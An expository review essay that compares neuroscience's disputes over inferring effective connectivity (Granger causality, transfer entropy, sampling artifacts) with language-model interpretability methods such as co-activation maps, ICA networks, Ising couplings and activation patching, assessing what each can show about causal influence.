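# Inferring causal influence from activation statistics: what neuroscience's effective connectivity disputes mean for AI interpretability

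## Background: connectivity in brains and in artificial networks

In neuroscience, effective connectivity is the causal influence that one part of a brain exerts on another. Neuroscientists can seldom measure it directly, so they record activity from many places at once, with scanners or electrodes, and try to infer from the statistics of those recordings which places influence which others. They have argued for about two decades over whether this can work at all. Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks turn inputs into outputs, face a similar problem. They can record what happens inside a language model while it processes text, and some now use these recordings alone to infer which parts of the model influence which others.

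Suppose a researcher records two components over many trials and finds that their activity has a correlation of about 0.7. The components might be two neurons in a cat's visual cortex, or two units in a language model that both become active on legal text. The correlation alone doesn't show whether changing one component would change the other. In a 1991 chapter on recordings from cats, Aertsen and Gerstein split correlated firing into three sources: the stimulus can modulate both neurons, unrecorded neurons can feed both, or one neuron can connect directly to the other. Similarly, in the language model, legal vocabulary may excite both units, an earlier unit may feed both, or one may feed the other.

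A *confounder* is a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither acts on the other. Examining only the two variables cannot rule one out because, as Mehler and Kording (2018) point out in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, a single third neuron could produce any joint pattern of activity in two others.

### Three kinds of connectivity

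*Structural connectivity* is the physical wiring, which consists of synapses and fibre tracts in a brain and weights in an artificial network. *Functional connectivity* is statistical dependence between the activities of two parts, with no claim about cause. *Effective connectivity* is the causal influence of one part on another.

Sporns (2007), in the encyclopedia article *Brain connectivity*, describes structural, functional and effective connectivity as matrices with a row and a column for each region. The structural matrix is sparse, and it is directed because a fibre can run from region 1 to region 2 without another running back. The functional matrix is full and symmetric. The correlation of region 1 with region 2 is the same as that of region 2 with region 1, so a correlation matrix cannot show direction. The effective matrix is full but not symmetric, and it can change with a person's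 task, while the wiring stays much the same from minute to minute.

Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, trace the idea of effective connectivity to Gerstein and Perkel, who in 1969 were trying to interpret simultaneous electrode recordings from several neurons. Aertsen, Gerstein and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamics of neuronal firing correlation*, then developed a procedure for splitting the correlation between two neurons' firing into a part that comes from the stimulus and a part that comes from interaction between the neurons. The procedure recovered the known circuit from simulated data, and in real neurons they found effective connectivity that changed quickly, in step with the stimulus.

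Karl Friston brought the distinction between functional and effective connectivity into brain imaging in a 1994 review. Two methods for imaging data followed in 2003: Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another, and dynamic causal modelling, which fits explicit equations for hidden neural activity and compares rival models.

The term "effective connectivity" has acquired two meanings. According to Friston and colleagues, it first referred to a model, the simplest circuit diagram that would explain the observed responses. Mehler and Kording insist on the everyday meaning, in which one region influences another if perturbing the first would change the second. The two meanings differ because a diagram can reproduce every recorded correlation and still wrongly predict the result of a perturbation, even with only two variables.

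### One correlation matrix, two causal structures

Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give a two-component example that can be checked by hand. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the activities of the components, and N₁ and N₂ be independent Gaussian noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1.

- In model A, Z₂ = N₂ and Z₁ = Z₂ + N₁, so component 2 drives component 1.
- In model B, Z₁ = √2 · N₁ and Z₂ = Z₁/2 + N₂/√2, so component 1 drives component 2.

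In both models, Z₁ has variance 2, Z₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Because everything is Gaussian with mean zero, these numbers determine the entire joint distribution, and no statistic of the recordings could distinguish the models.

Suppose we force Z₁ to be 3, regardless of its usual causes. Weichwald and Peters write this intervention as do(Z₁ := 3). In model A, the mean of Z₂ stays at 0 and its variance at 1. In model B, its mean rises to 1.5 and its variance drops to 0.5. The full example has a third variable downstream, Z₃ = Z₁ + 5Z₂ + N₃ in both models. The models differ more on this variable, because the same intervention gives Z₃ a mean of 3 in model A and 10.5 in model B. Forcing Z₃ itself would not distinguish the models, because it changes neither Z₁ nor Z₂ in either one.

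Statisticians call a model *identifiable* when enough data would single it out among the candidates. Recordings alone cannot distinguish A from B. A program that fits by maximum likelihood gives both the same score on any data set, and which one it returns may depend on starting values or numerical precision. Weichwald and Peters mention assumptions that can break the tie, such as that all the noise terms have equal variance. Under this assumption only model A fits the data, because model B needs noise of variance 2 in one equation and 1/2 in the other. But the inferred direction of the arrow then depends on the assumption about noise, and may be wrong if that assumption is false.

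### What brain recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue draws in more oxygenated blood than it uses, and the scanner can detect the surplus because haemoglobin's magnetic properties depend on whether it carries oxygen. This response is slow, typically peaking about four seconds after the neural activity, and a new image is taken every few seconds (Friston, 2009, *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*). *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* gives the usual signal change as 0.5% to 1.5%, which is weak compared with the noise. Each data point comes from a *voxel*, a small block of tissue containing many neurons with quite different functions.

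Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, which are too large and too far away to detect single cells. *Spikes*, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another, last about 0.3 milliseconds, so those of neighbouring neurons rarely coincide and the electrodes do not register them. Arriving spikes cause slower voltage changes in the receiving neuron. These last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to add up across many cells, and *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* explains that they generate the EEG. EEG measures timing to the millisecond but locates activity less precisely, because the electric field spreads through brain, skull and skin with no measurable delay. Mehler and Kording warn that this spread, called volume conduction, can create connectivity between sensors where none exists between the brain areas.

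Spike recordings come from fine electrodes inside the brain, usually an animal's. Software then sorts the pulses by the neuron that probably fired them. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports 699 probe insertions in 139 mice. These found 621,733 units, but only 75,708 passed strict tests for being a single neuron, about 108 per probe. Most of those neurons were never recorded together. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* describes eight-probe sessions that simultaneously recorded up to about 3,000 neurons in one mouse, still a tiny fraction of its brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Mind the gap*, a review of EEG technology, and the average pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, makes some 7,000 connections.

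### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes an output from it and adds that output to it. The running total, called the *residual stream*, is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and later layers take their input from it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

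A layer has two main parts. Its *attention heads* move information between token positions. For example, a head at the word "it" might bring in information from an earlier noun. The heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its result to the residual stream. The other part is a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which handles one position at a time. It computes a list of intermediate values, the MLP *neurons*, and adds a weighted combination of them to the stream. The *activation* of any of these components is its value on a given input.

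MLP neurons are awkward units of analysis, even though they seem the obvious counterpart to brain cells. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things; it might fire for capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A common explanation is that a vector of n numbers can encode far more than n concepts if each concept has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. To find such directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that reconstructs the model's activations from a large set of learned directions, using only a few for any one input. Each direction is an *SAE feature*. These features are not part of the original model, and they reflect the SAE's partly random training as well as the model itself.

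In a transformer, structural connectivity is the weights, and it links almost all components, because whatever one component adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer. Functional connectivity includes *co-activation*, the tendency of two components to be active on the same inputs or tokens. Effective connectivity is the effect that changing one component would have on another. A *circuit* is a set of components, with the connections among them, that researchers identify as carrying out a particular behaviour.

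### Observing, intervening, and the gradient in between

An *observational* method records activations without changing them. Examples include correlation, Granger causality and *probes*, which are classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. Probes often predict well, but Weichwald and Peters show that one variable can predict another well without influencing it. In their example, Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals ten times Y plus noise. X₂ predicts Y almost perfectly, far better than X₁ does, even though changing X₂ has no effect on Y.

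An *intervention* sets an internal quantity to a chosen value and measures what changes downstream. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of a component z on some output measure m, for an input x, as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where z₁ is the component's natural value and z₂ the imposed one. In an *ablation*, z₂ removes the component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. In *activation patching*, z₂ is the activation the component had on another input. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on "The Colosseum is in", copy one attention head's output from the Colosseum run into a fresh Eiffel Tower run, and see how far the probability of "Paris" falls.

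Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compare activation patching to optogenetics, which controls genetically targeted neurons with light, in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Most ways of perturbing a human brain are cruder. Magnetic stimulation through the skull, for example, acts on a broad area, and Weichwald and Peters do not count it as a targeted intervention, meaning one where the researcher can list exactly which variables changed.

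Changing the stimulus is not a targeted intervention either. In one example, alcohol slows three brain regions, and one of them is already known to drive the other two. Randomly assigning people to drink beer cannot show whether those two also influence each other, because every candidate wiring predicts the same response. Changing a language model's prompt has the same limitation, since the resulting change in output does not implicate any particular component, as Mueller and colleagues note. Even with targeted interventions, telling the candidate structures apart can take up to d separate experiments when there are d variables and possible hidden causes.

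Patching every component of a large model is slow, since N components need N runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all N effects from a small fixed number of passes. It uses the gradient, the slope of the output measure with respect to each component at its current value, and takes

IE ≈ (z₁ − z₂) · ∂m/∂z.

This method falls between observation and intervention. The gradient comes from the model's own equations, so a researcher with only a table of activations could not compute it. But nobody has set z to z₂, which is why Mueller and colleagues classify such methods as technically not causal. They add that the approximation is not always accurate. It goes wrong where the function is nonlinear. For example, suppose the output stays at zero until z exceeds 1 and then rises one for one with z. At z = 0 the slope is zero, so the method predicts no effect, but setting z to 3 would raise the output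 by 2.

### What each kind of researcher has access to

One of the larger differences between the fields is how well researchers can observe the wiring. According to Sporns, only invasive tracing can demonstrate direct connections between neurons for certain, and the diffusion scans that work in living people lack the resolution to do so. An interpretability researcher can read every weight from a file, and can run a model twice on the same input and get the same activations, apart from small hardware-dependent rounding differences. A neuroscientist can repeat a stimulus, but the brain's state will have changed since the first presentation.

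| | fMRI or EEG in people | Spike recording in animals | Language model with available weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units recorded | No single neurons; each signal pools a great many | Up to about 3,000 neurons at once in a mouse, a tiny share | All of them |
| Noise | Strong, including head motion, heartbeat and breathing in fMRI | Sorting errors; some units mix several neurons | No measurement noise; small rounding differences |
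| Timing | Seconds for fMRI, milliseconds for EEG | Individual spikes | Exact order of computation, layer by layer |
| Wiring | Large fibre tracts, from diffusion scans | Direct connections, through invasive tracing | Every weight |
| Exact replay | No | No | Yes, up to rounding |
| Cost of interventions | Broad stimulation through the skull; implanted electrodes mainly in patients who need surgery | Surgery, often with genetic preparation for optogenetics | About one extra run of the model for each change |

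The last column applies only to people who have the weights. Ku and colleagues note that outsiders cannot directly observe the internal states of proprietary models, so outside researchers can study only the models' behaviour.

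## Building network maps from co-activation in language models

Researchers can record every activation in a single run of a language model on a text, so co-activation statistics are easy to collect. They have used these statistics to build several kinds of network map. Some maps only sort components into groups, while others also have edges between components, sometimes with arrows. Evidence that components form a group does not necessarily support the edges between them.

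### Correlated features in adjacent layers

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, draw a separate map for each prompt. Their model is Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with a ready-made SAE at each layer that splits the residual stream into 16,384 features. A typical prompt lists the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then stops just before the model has to name the capital of China. They build the map in four steps:

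1. At each layer, keep every feature that ranks among the five most active at any token of the prompt.
2. Correlate each kept feature with each kept feature in the next layer, across the prompt's tokens. Where the correlation exceeds 0.9, draw an arrow from the earlier feature to the later one.
3. Discard features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, then any feature left without an edge.
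4. Split the rest into connected components, which are sets of features joined by some chain of edges, ignoring the arrows.

The prompt has only about thirty tokens, so a correlation of 0.9 is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose a feature in one layer and a feature in the next are both active only on the token "China". Their correlation is exactly 1, whatever their activation levels, because both are zero at every other token. The edge shows that both features respond to the same word. The first may drive the second, but a shared upstream driver or copying through the residual stream would produce the same edge.

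Deng and colleagues take the direction of the arrows from the order of the layers, not from the correlations. This rule gets the direction of any real influence right, because a later layer cannot affect an earlier one while the model reads a prompt. But it also puts arrows on spurious edges.

To find out which components mattered, they ablated each one and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Usually two or three components had far larger effects than the rest. Before ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome, which are still capitals, but not China's. When they also amplified the Nigeria component, the model answered "Abuja" with a probability of 87%.

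They then ran this kind of substitution, called *steering*, across three tasks. They replaced the concept (China with Nigeria), the relation (capital with currency), or both, and counted how often the model gave the answer that matched the replacement.

| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
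| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The verb averages combine very different results. Steering towards "first letter" worked 81% of the time and towards "capitalize" 31%, but steering towards "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that these last three relations depend more on context, and that attention heads may capture them better.

The high scores are impressive, partly because the test prompts were worded differently from the ones used to find the components. But two of the researchers' choices inflate them. They picked the components for each concept and relation by hand, with rules that varied by task, and they set the steering strength to whatever gave the highest success rate on the prompts they were scoring. For countries, success fell from 96% at a strength of 0.1 to 54% at 0.2 and 22% at 0.25.

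Steering with only the most influential feature gave 83%, 83% and 75% on country facts, so the other features in the groups do help. Deng and colleagues report no comparison with an equally large group chosen without correlations, such as the sparse features most active on the country's name, so it is hard to say how much the correlation step contributed. The groups were fairly specific in two of the three tasks. Ablating country components left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation, whereas ablating verb components cut accuracy on every task to between 63% and 73%.

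### Testing a group and testing an edge

The edges determine which features belong to a component, but steering uses only the resulting list of features. Reversing every arrow in the China component, or rewiring its features in any way that kept them connected, would not change the experiment's success rates.

To see what testing an edge requires, let x be an input, A and B two features, and y the output.

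- In circuit 1, A = x, B = x and y = A + B.
- In circuit 2, A = x, B = A and y = A + B.
- In circuit 3, A = x, B = x and y = 2A.

All three circuits produce identical recordings for every x. Ablating A and B together sends y to 0 in all three, which shows that the group matters but not that only circuit 2 has an edge from A to B. When x = 1, ablating A alone leaves y at 1 in circuit 1 but sends it to 0 in circuits 2 and 3. To distinguish circuits 2 and 3, we have to look at B, which falls to 0 in circuit 2 and stays at 1 in circuit 3.

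Deng and colleagues ablated individual features but measured only the effect on the model's output. These experiments can show which features matter and in which layers. For example, the researchers found that most concept components start in the first layer, while relation components are mainly in later ones. But they didn't check whether ablating a feature changed the feature its arrow points to. Checking this would have taken little extra computation, because the same runs also produce the next layer's activations.

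*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports this kind of test on a model trained on cell data instead of text. The researchers ablated each of 4,065 SAE features at layer 5, one at a time, and measured the change in every feature at three later layers. They kept an edge when the change was consistent across cells and larger than half a standard deviation. This left 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per ablated feature. Each edge represents a measured effect of one feature on another, although the effect may pass through features in between.

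Estimating the edges first and then testing a sample takes less computation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) estimates edge weights with a first-order approximation, like the attribution patching described earlier, and compares the 40 strongest cross-layer edges in each graph with the effects of actual interventions. The direction of the effect, up or down, matched for nearly 100% of edges on average and for at least 95% in every graph. Agreement on the size of the effect was weaker and declined in longer conversations. This test can catch false edges among the strongest ones, but it cannot find edges that the approximation missed.

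Most work on co-activation examines only groups of components. For example, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) clusters attention heads by co-activation and then ablates whole clusters. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), ranks co-activation without adequate controls as weak evidence that a feature has a mechanistic role, and recommends a targeted intervention with a predicted effect. It also notes that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so replacing the model's activations with an edited reconstruction changes the feature and also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture. Deng and colleagues edit activations this way at every layer.

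### Functional networks from independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard way to find networks in fMRI data. It treats the recorded signals as a mixture of hidden sources and looks for sources that are as statistically independent as possible. The model is X = AS, where the matrix X holds the recordings, S the sources and A the mixing weights. Each source's weights show which voxels take part and how strongly. Applying a cut-off to these weights turns each source into a list of voxels, which neuroscientists call a functional network.

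In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply ICA to language models, treating MLP outputs as voxels and successive tokens as time points. They call these outputs neurons, but each is a single number in an MLP's output vector, not a neuron inside the MLP. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these units and ChatGLM3-6B has 114,688. The method groups the units but draws no edges between them and assigns no directions.

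To see whether the same networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts, then ran ICA separately on each of 100 other texts. They counted a network as matching a template when the number of units the two shared, divided by the number of units in either, exceeded 0.2. This standard is loose, since two networks of 30 units reach 0.2 when they share only 10. That is still far more than chance, because two random sets of 30 units in GPT-2 would share about 0.1 of a unit on average.

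Their counts over four types of text (news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code) add up to 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues think that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components per text are too few to recover the templates. Running ICA with more components on longer texts could test this, but they report no such test. They may be right, but the counts are equally consistent with larger models having few stable networks of this kind.

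They intervened by ablating whole networks, which they call masking. In GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify news stories, masking one network of 36 units cut accuracy from 86% to 57%, and masking another of 21 units cut it to 66%. For six of the ten networks, masking the network alone lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Masking all ten together cut accuracy to 56%, only slightly lower than masking the 36-unit network alone. ICA had found some very important units, but belonging to one of its networks did not by itself mean a unit was important.

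As a control, randomly masking 15% of GPT-2's units did little damage. Accuracy on a sentiment test fell from 92% to 91%, whereas masking the ten networks, which made up less than 2% of the units, lowered it to 54%. But the control was poorly matched to the networks. ICA's weights are on the same scale as the original signals, so a fixed cut-off probably favours units whose outputs vary widely, and a random sample would contain few of these. A better control would mask the same number of highly variable units from outside the networks.

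Masking ten networks in Qwen, one of the larger models, reduced its accuracy on the sentiment test from 84% to zero. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving recognizable answers. Liu and colleagues do describe a severe loss of coherent text. The result supports the claim that the masked units matter to the model in general, but it is little evidence that a network performs a particular function.

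They also tried the reverse, keeping only the units in the networks and masking everything else. In GPT-2, 865 units were enough to match the full model at recognizing duplicate questions, but judging whether sentences were grammatical required 2,109, or 23% of the total. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to shrink models. Its method rescales each unit's signal to a common variance, then runs ICA one layer at a time. With 20% of Vicuna-7B removed, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 16.4, against 16.7 for the closest rival method and 11.3 for the full model. The networks therefore help in deciding what to keep, but the improvement over the rival method was small.

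The same group's later work no longer uses interventions. In *FNF* (functional network fingerprint), Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use ICA to detect whether one model derives from another. They feed both models the same ten texts, extract 64 networks from each model, and average the activity within each network at every token. They then correlate every network in one model with every network in the other. The score is the highest of the 4,096 average correlations.

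LLaMA2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. Two models with the same architecture but separate training scored only 0.30 and 0.21 against the chat version. The separation is less clear across model sizes. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46 with its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling and 0.38 with the unrelated LLaMA3-8B. These scores are reasonable evidence of common ancestry, but they also show clearly that correlation can occur without influence. The two LLaMA2 models run separately, so activity in one cannot affect activity in the other. Yet a network in one tracks a network in the other almost perfectly because the models have similar weights and are given the same text.

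### Ising couplings between features

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, try to remove links between features that arise only through a third feature. They use the *Ising model*, which physicists devised for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to populations of neurons. When an SAE splits a concept across several features, they want to identify which features belong together. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, but the SAE spreads that circle over many features. They call such a curve or surface a *manifold*.

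The model ignores how strongly a feature is active. It sets sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and to −1 if it is not, and gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ adjusts for how readily feature i is active in general. The number Jᵢⱼ is the *coupling* between features i and j. If we hold every other feature fixed and switch j from inactive to active, the log-odds that i is active change by 4Jᵢⱼ. A coupling of zero means that j tells us nothing more about i once we know the state of all the others. A correlation takes no account of the others.

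Suppose that feature B has a coupling of 1 with both A and C, that A and C have a coupling of zero with each other, and that every h is zero. B's correlation with each of the other two is then tanh(1), or 0.76. A and C have a correlation of 0.76², or 0.58, only because both are coupled to B. A map based on correlations might well include an edge between A and C that a map based on couplings would omit.

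Couplings can also add links that correlations lack. Let A and C be independent coin flips that both drive B, each raising the log-odds that B is active by 4 when it switches on. A and C have a correlation of zero, but their coupling is −½ ln cosh 2, or about −0.66. They are dependent when B is held fixed. For example, if B is active, finding A active makes C less likely to be active, because A already accounts for B's activity. A map of couplings would join A and C even though neither affects the other and nothing drives both.

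A coupling also has no direction, since Jᵢⱼ equals Jⱼᵢ. The couplings in the first example would be the same whether A drives B and B drives C, the chain runs backwards, or B drives both A and C. The features that Bhalla and colleagues study cannot act on one another at all, because a single SAE at layer 19 computes them in parallel from the same activation vector. When Bhalla and colleagues describe "direct" interactions and inhibition between features, these terms can therefore only refer to statistical relationships. For example, a feature for Monday and one for Tuesday may have a strongly negative coupling because few sentences concern both days. The SAE may add to the effect because it keeps only a limited number of features active, so keeping one can mean dropping another.

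The method infers groups of features. Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings, ignore their signs, and run a standard algorithm that finds clusters of strongly linked features. Ignoring the signs makes sense for this purpose because features that cover different parts of one manifold often exclude each other.

Bhalla and colleagues first checked the method on artificial data with known groups. Each data point was a sum of points from four shapes, drawn from a collection of 48 that included circles, spheres and spirals. The couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes most clearly when the SAE kept about 8 to 16 features active. This is good evidence that the method can recover groups under the right conditions. But they also want couplings to separate features that share a manifold from features whose concepts merely occur together in text, as thunder and lightning do. The artificial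 data could not test this because they chose the four shapes uniformly at random, so no two tended to occur together.

On Llama, they compared five measures of similarity, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. Couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while ordinary correlation of activation levels did not. A much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, also worked well, so nine features are not enough to show that the Ising model justifies its added complexity. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not looked for, about measurement error and uncertainty in scientific writing.

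Bhalla and colleagues intervened on the model, but not on these groups. They shifted its layer-19 activations step by step from the average for one value of a concept towards the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly. This shows that position along the manifold affects the output. But they worked out the path from the raw activations, without using the couplings or the groups, so the result would have been the same even if every coupling had been wrong. They call grouping features after the fact an unreliable workaround until someone builds a replacement for SAEs that treats whole manifolds as its units.

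## Predicting one component from another's past

Correlations and Ising couplings have no direction, but recordings made over time also show the order of events, and causes come before their effects. Norbert Wiener suggested using this order to detect influence, and in the 1960s the economist Clive Granger turned the suggestion into a statistical test. Y *Granger-causes* X if the pasts of X and Y together predict X better than X's past alone.

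### Two regressions and their errors

The standard measure, which Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, set out for neuroscientists, compares two regressions. One predicts X from its own past alone, and the other adds the past of Y:

Xₜ = Σ aⱼXₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ

Xₜ = Σ a′ⱼXₜ₋ⱼ + Σ bⱼYₜ₋ⱼ + ε′ₜ

The regressions are *nested*, meaning that the shorter one is the longer one with every b set to zero. Granger causality is the log ratio of their error variances:

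F(Y→X) = ln( var(ε) / var(ε′) ).

Suppose Y is pure noise with variance 1, and Xₜ equals Yₜ₋₁ plus independent noise with variance 1. X's past does not help predict X, so the short regression has an error variance of 2. Adding Y's past reduces it to 1, so F is ln 2, or about 0.69. In the other direction F is zero, because nothing predicts Y. The correlation between Xₜ and Yₜ₋₁ is about 0.71, the same as in Weichwald and Peters's pair of indistinguishable models, but here the time order favours one direction.

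Looking at only two series at a time can still mislead. Ding and colleagues describe a chain in which Y drives Z and Z drives X, so Y's past predicts X even though Y has no direct connection to it. They also describe a source Z that drives two series with different delays, so the series that receives the input earlier predicts the other. If Z was recorded, *conditional* Granger causality handles both cases by adding Z's past to both regressions.

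*Transfer entropy*, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, expresses the same idea without assuming a linear regression. Following Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, we can write it for two series as

T(Y→X) = I( Xₜ ; Y⁻ | X⁻ ),

where the minus sign denotes everything up to but not including time t. The right-hand side is a *conditional mutual information*. It measures how much Y's past reduces our uncertainty about Xₜ if we already know X's past. The unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

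The same three researchers proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) that F is twice T when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. In the example above, T is therefore 0.35 nats. Nonlinear versions of Granger causality add nothing for such data, according to *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), because a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process is always linear.

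With other data, Granger causality and transfer entropy can disagree. If Y is symmetric noise around zero and Xₜ equals Yₜ₋₁² plus noise, the linear regression finds nothing, because Y is uncorrelated with its own square, but transfer entropy is positive. Transfer entropy is also harder to estimate, and according to the 2009 paper there was no known general formula for its distribution under chance, which makes significance tests difficult. Granger causality has a known distribution in large samples.

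### The dispute over Granger causality in neuroscience

In August 2017 Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon, of Massachusetts General Hospital, published a critique of Granger causality in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argued, with a simulation for each point, that the usual estimates are unreliable and that the measure leaves out how the receiving region responds. Stokes had already made the main arguments in his 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*.

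To show that the estimates can be unreliable, they simulated three nodes that resonate at 40, 10 and 50 Hz, with node 1 driving node 2 and node 2 driving node 3. They used John Geweke's version of the measure, which divides F among frequencies. Three past time steps are enough to describe the three nodes together, but regressions with three steps gave strongly biased estimates. Regressions with twenty steps gave estimates that varied widely from one simulated recording to the next. The estimates could contain false peaks and even negative values, although the true quantity cannot be negative.

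Fitting the two regressions separately causes the problem. The short regression omits a node, so the remaining nodes' histories have to account for that node's influence, and in general no finite number of past steps does this perfectly. Including only a few steps leaves out part of the history, while including many requires estimating too many coefficients from limited data.

Stokes and Purdon simulated one node driving another to test whether Granger causality reflects the receiver's dynamics. They kept the transmitter at 50 Hz and set the receiver's resonance to 10, 30 or 50 Hz. The receiver behaved very differently in the three cases, but Granger causality was identical.

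A simpler system shows why. Let

Xₜ = aXₜ₋₁ + Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Y and ε are independent noise with variance 1. Anyone who knows X's past can subtract aXₜ₋₁, whatever the value of a. What remains is Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, so the error variances are 2 and 1 and F is ln 2 for every a between −1 and 1. Now raise Y by 1 for a single time step. If a is 0, X rises by 1 for one step and then returns to normal. If a is 0.9, it rises by 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10. The total response is ten times as large, with no change in Granger causality.

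Two groups replied within weeks. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, pointed out that researchers had known of the estimation problem since 2006 and had already solved it by fitting only the long regression and deriving the short one from it. They used this method on 10,000 runs of the three-node simulation, each with 500 time points. The negative values and the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared, though some ordinary sampling error remained. They also said that their own software, which had been downloaded more than 3,500 times, already worked this way, contrary to what Stokes and Purdon had written.

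In *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) reran both simulations. A *state-space* estimator, which also needs only one fitted model, closely followed the true values in the three-node system. They confirmed that the measure doesn't depend on the receiver's dynamics but considered this reasonable. In their view, a closely related measure gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the transmitter. Multiplying this share by the receiver's total power gives the amount of power that comes from the transmitter, which does depend on the receiver's dynamics.

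Barnett and colleagues defended the property differently. They classify Granger causality as directed *functional* connectivity, a description of information flow, and leave physical mechanism to methods such as dynamic causal modelling. Barrett and Barnett had made a similar argument four years earlier in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism* (2013). By "effect" they mean the reduction in prediction error, not the change an intervention would cause. Rescaling X or Y, or adding a multiple of X to Y, changes the regression coefficients but not the Granger causality from Y to X, so no single number can track both the coefficients and the independent predictive information.

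In their 2017 rejoinder, *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, Stokes and Purdon conceded that fitting a single model solves the estimation problem and said they regretted misdescribing the software. They also noted that many analysts still fit separate models, probably unaware of the consequences. They maintained their objection about the receiver, calling the property "highly problematic" for neuroscience, where researchers usually want to explain an observed effect. They doubted that people who compute an information flow would avoid interpreting it as a mechanism.

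Better estimators have therefore resolved the complaint about bias and variance, at least for anyone who uses them. They cannot resolve the complaint about the receiver, because both sides accept the same mathematics and disagree about whether it answers the questions neuroscientists ask. Barnett and colleagues are right that the measure correctly captures what it is defined to capture, but defending it this way means giving up its most important use for effective connectivity, which is predicting what would happen if someone stimulated or silenced Y. In the example with a = 0.9, a researcher who knew only that F was ln 2 could not tell whether the total response would be 1 or 10.

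In 2018 Barnett and colleagues replied to the rejoinder and again defended information flow as a meaningful quantity. They agreed that other problems remain, including changes in the system over time, nonlinearity, outside influences, measurement noise and the sampling rate.

### How the sampling rate changes the answer

Neurons act on one another in continuous time, but a recording captures their activity only at intervals. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction*, simulated two neurons with a single connection, from Y to X. When they sampled the voltages every half millisecond, Granger causality was 0.00083 from Y to X and 0.00001 in the other direction, which matched the simulated connection.

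They then varied the sampling interval, using a stronger input to the neurons. As the interval grew, Granger causality from Y to X rose and fell, almost vanishing with each increase of about 2 milliseconds. At some intervals, Granger causality from X to Y also became positive, although there was no connection in that direction.

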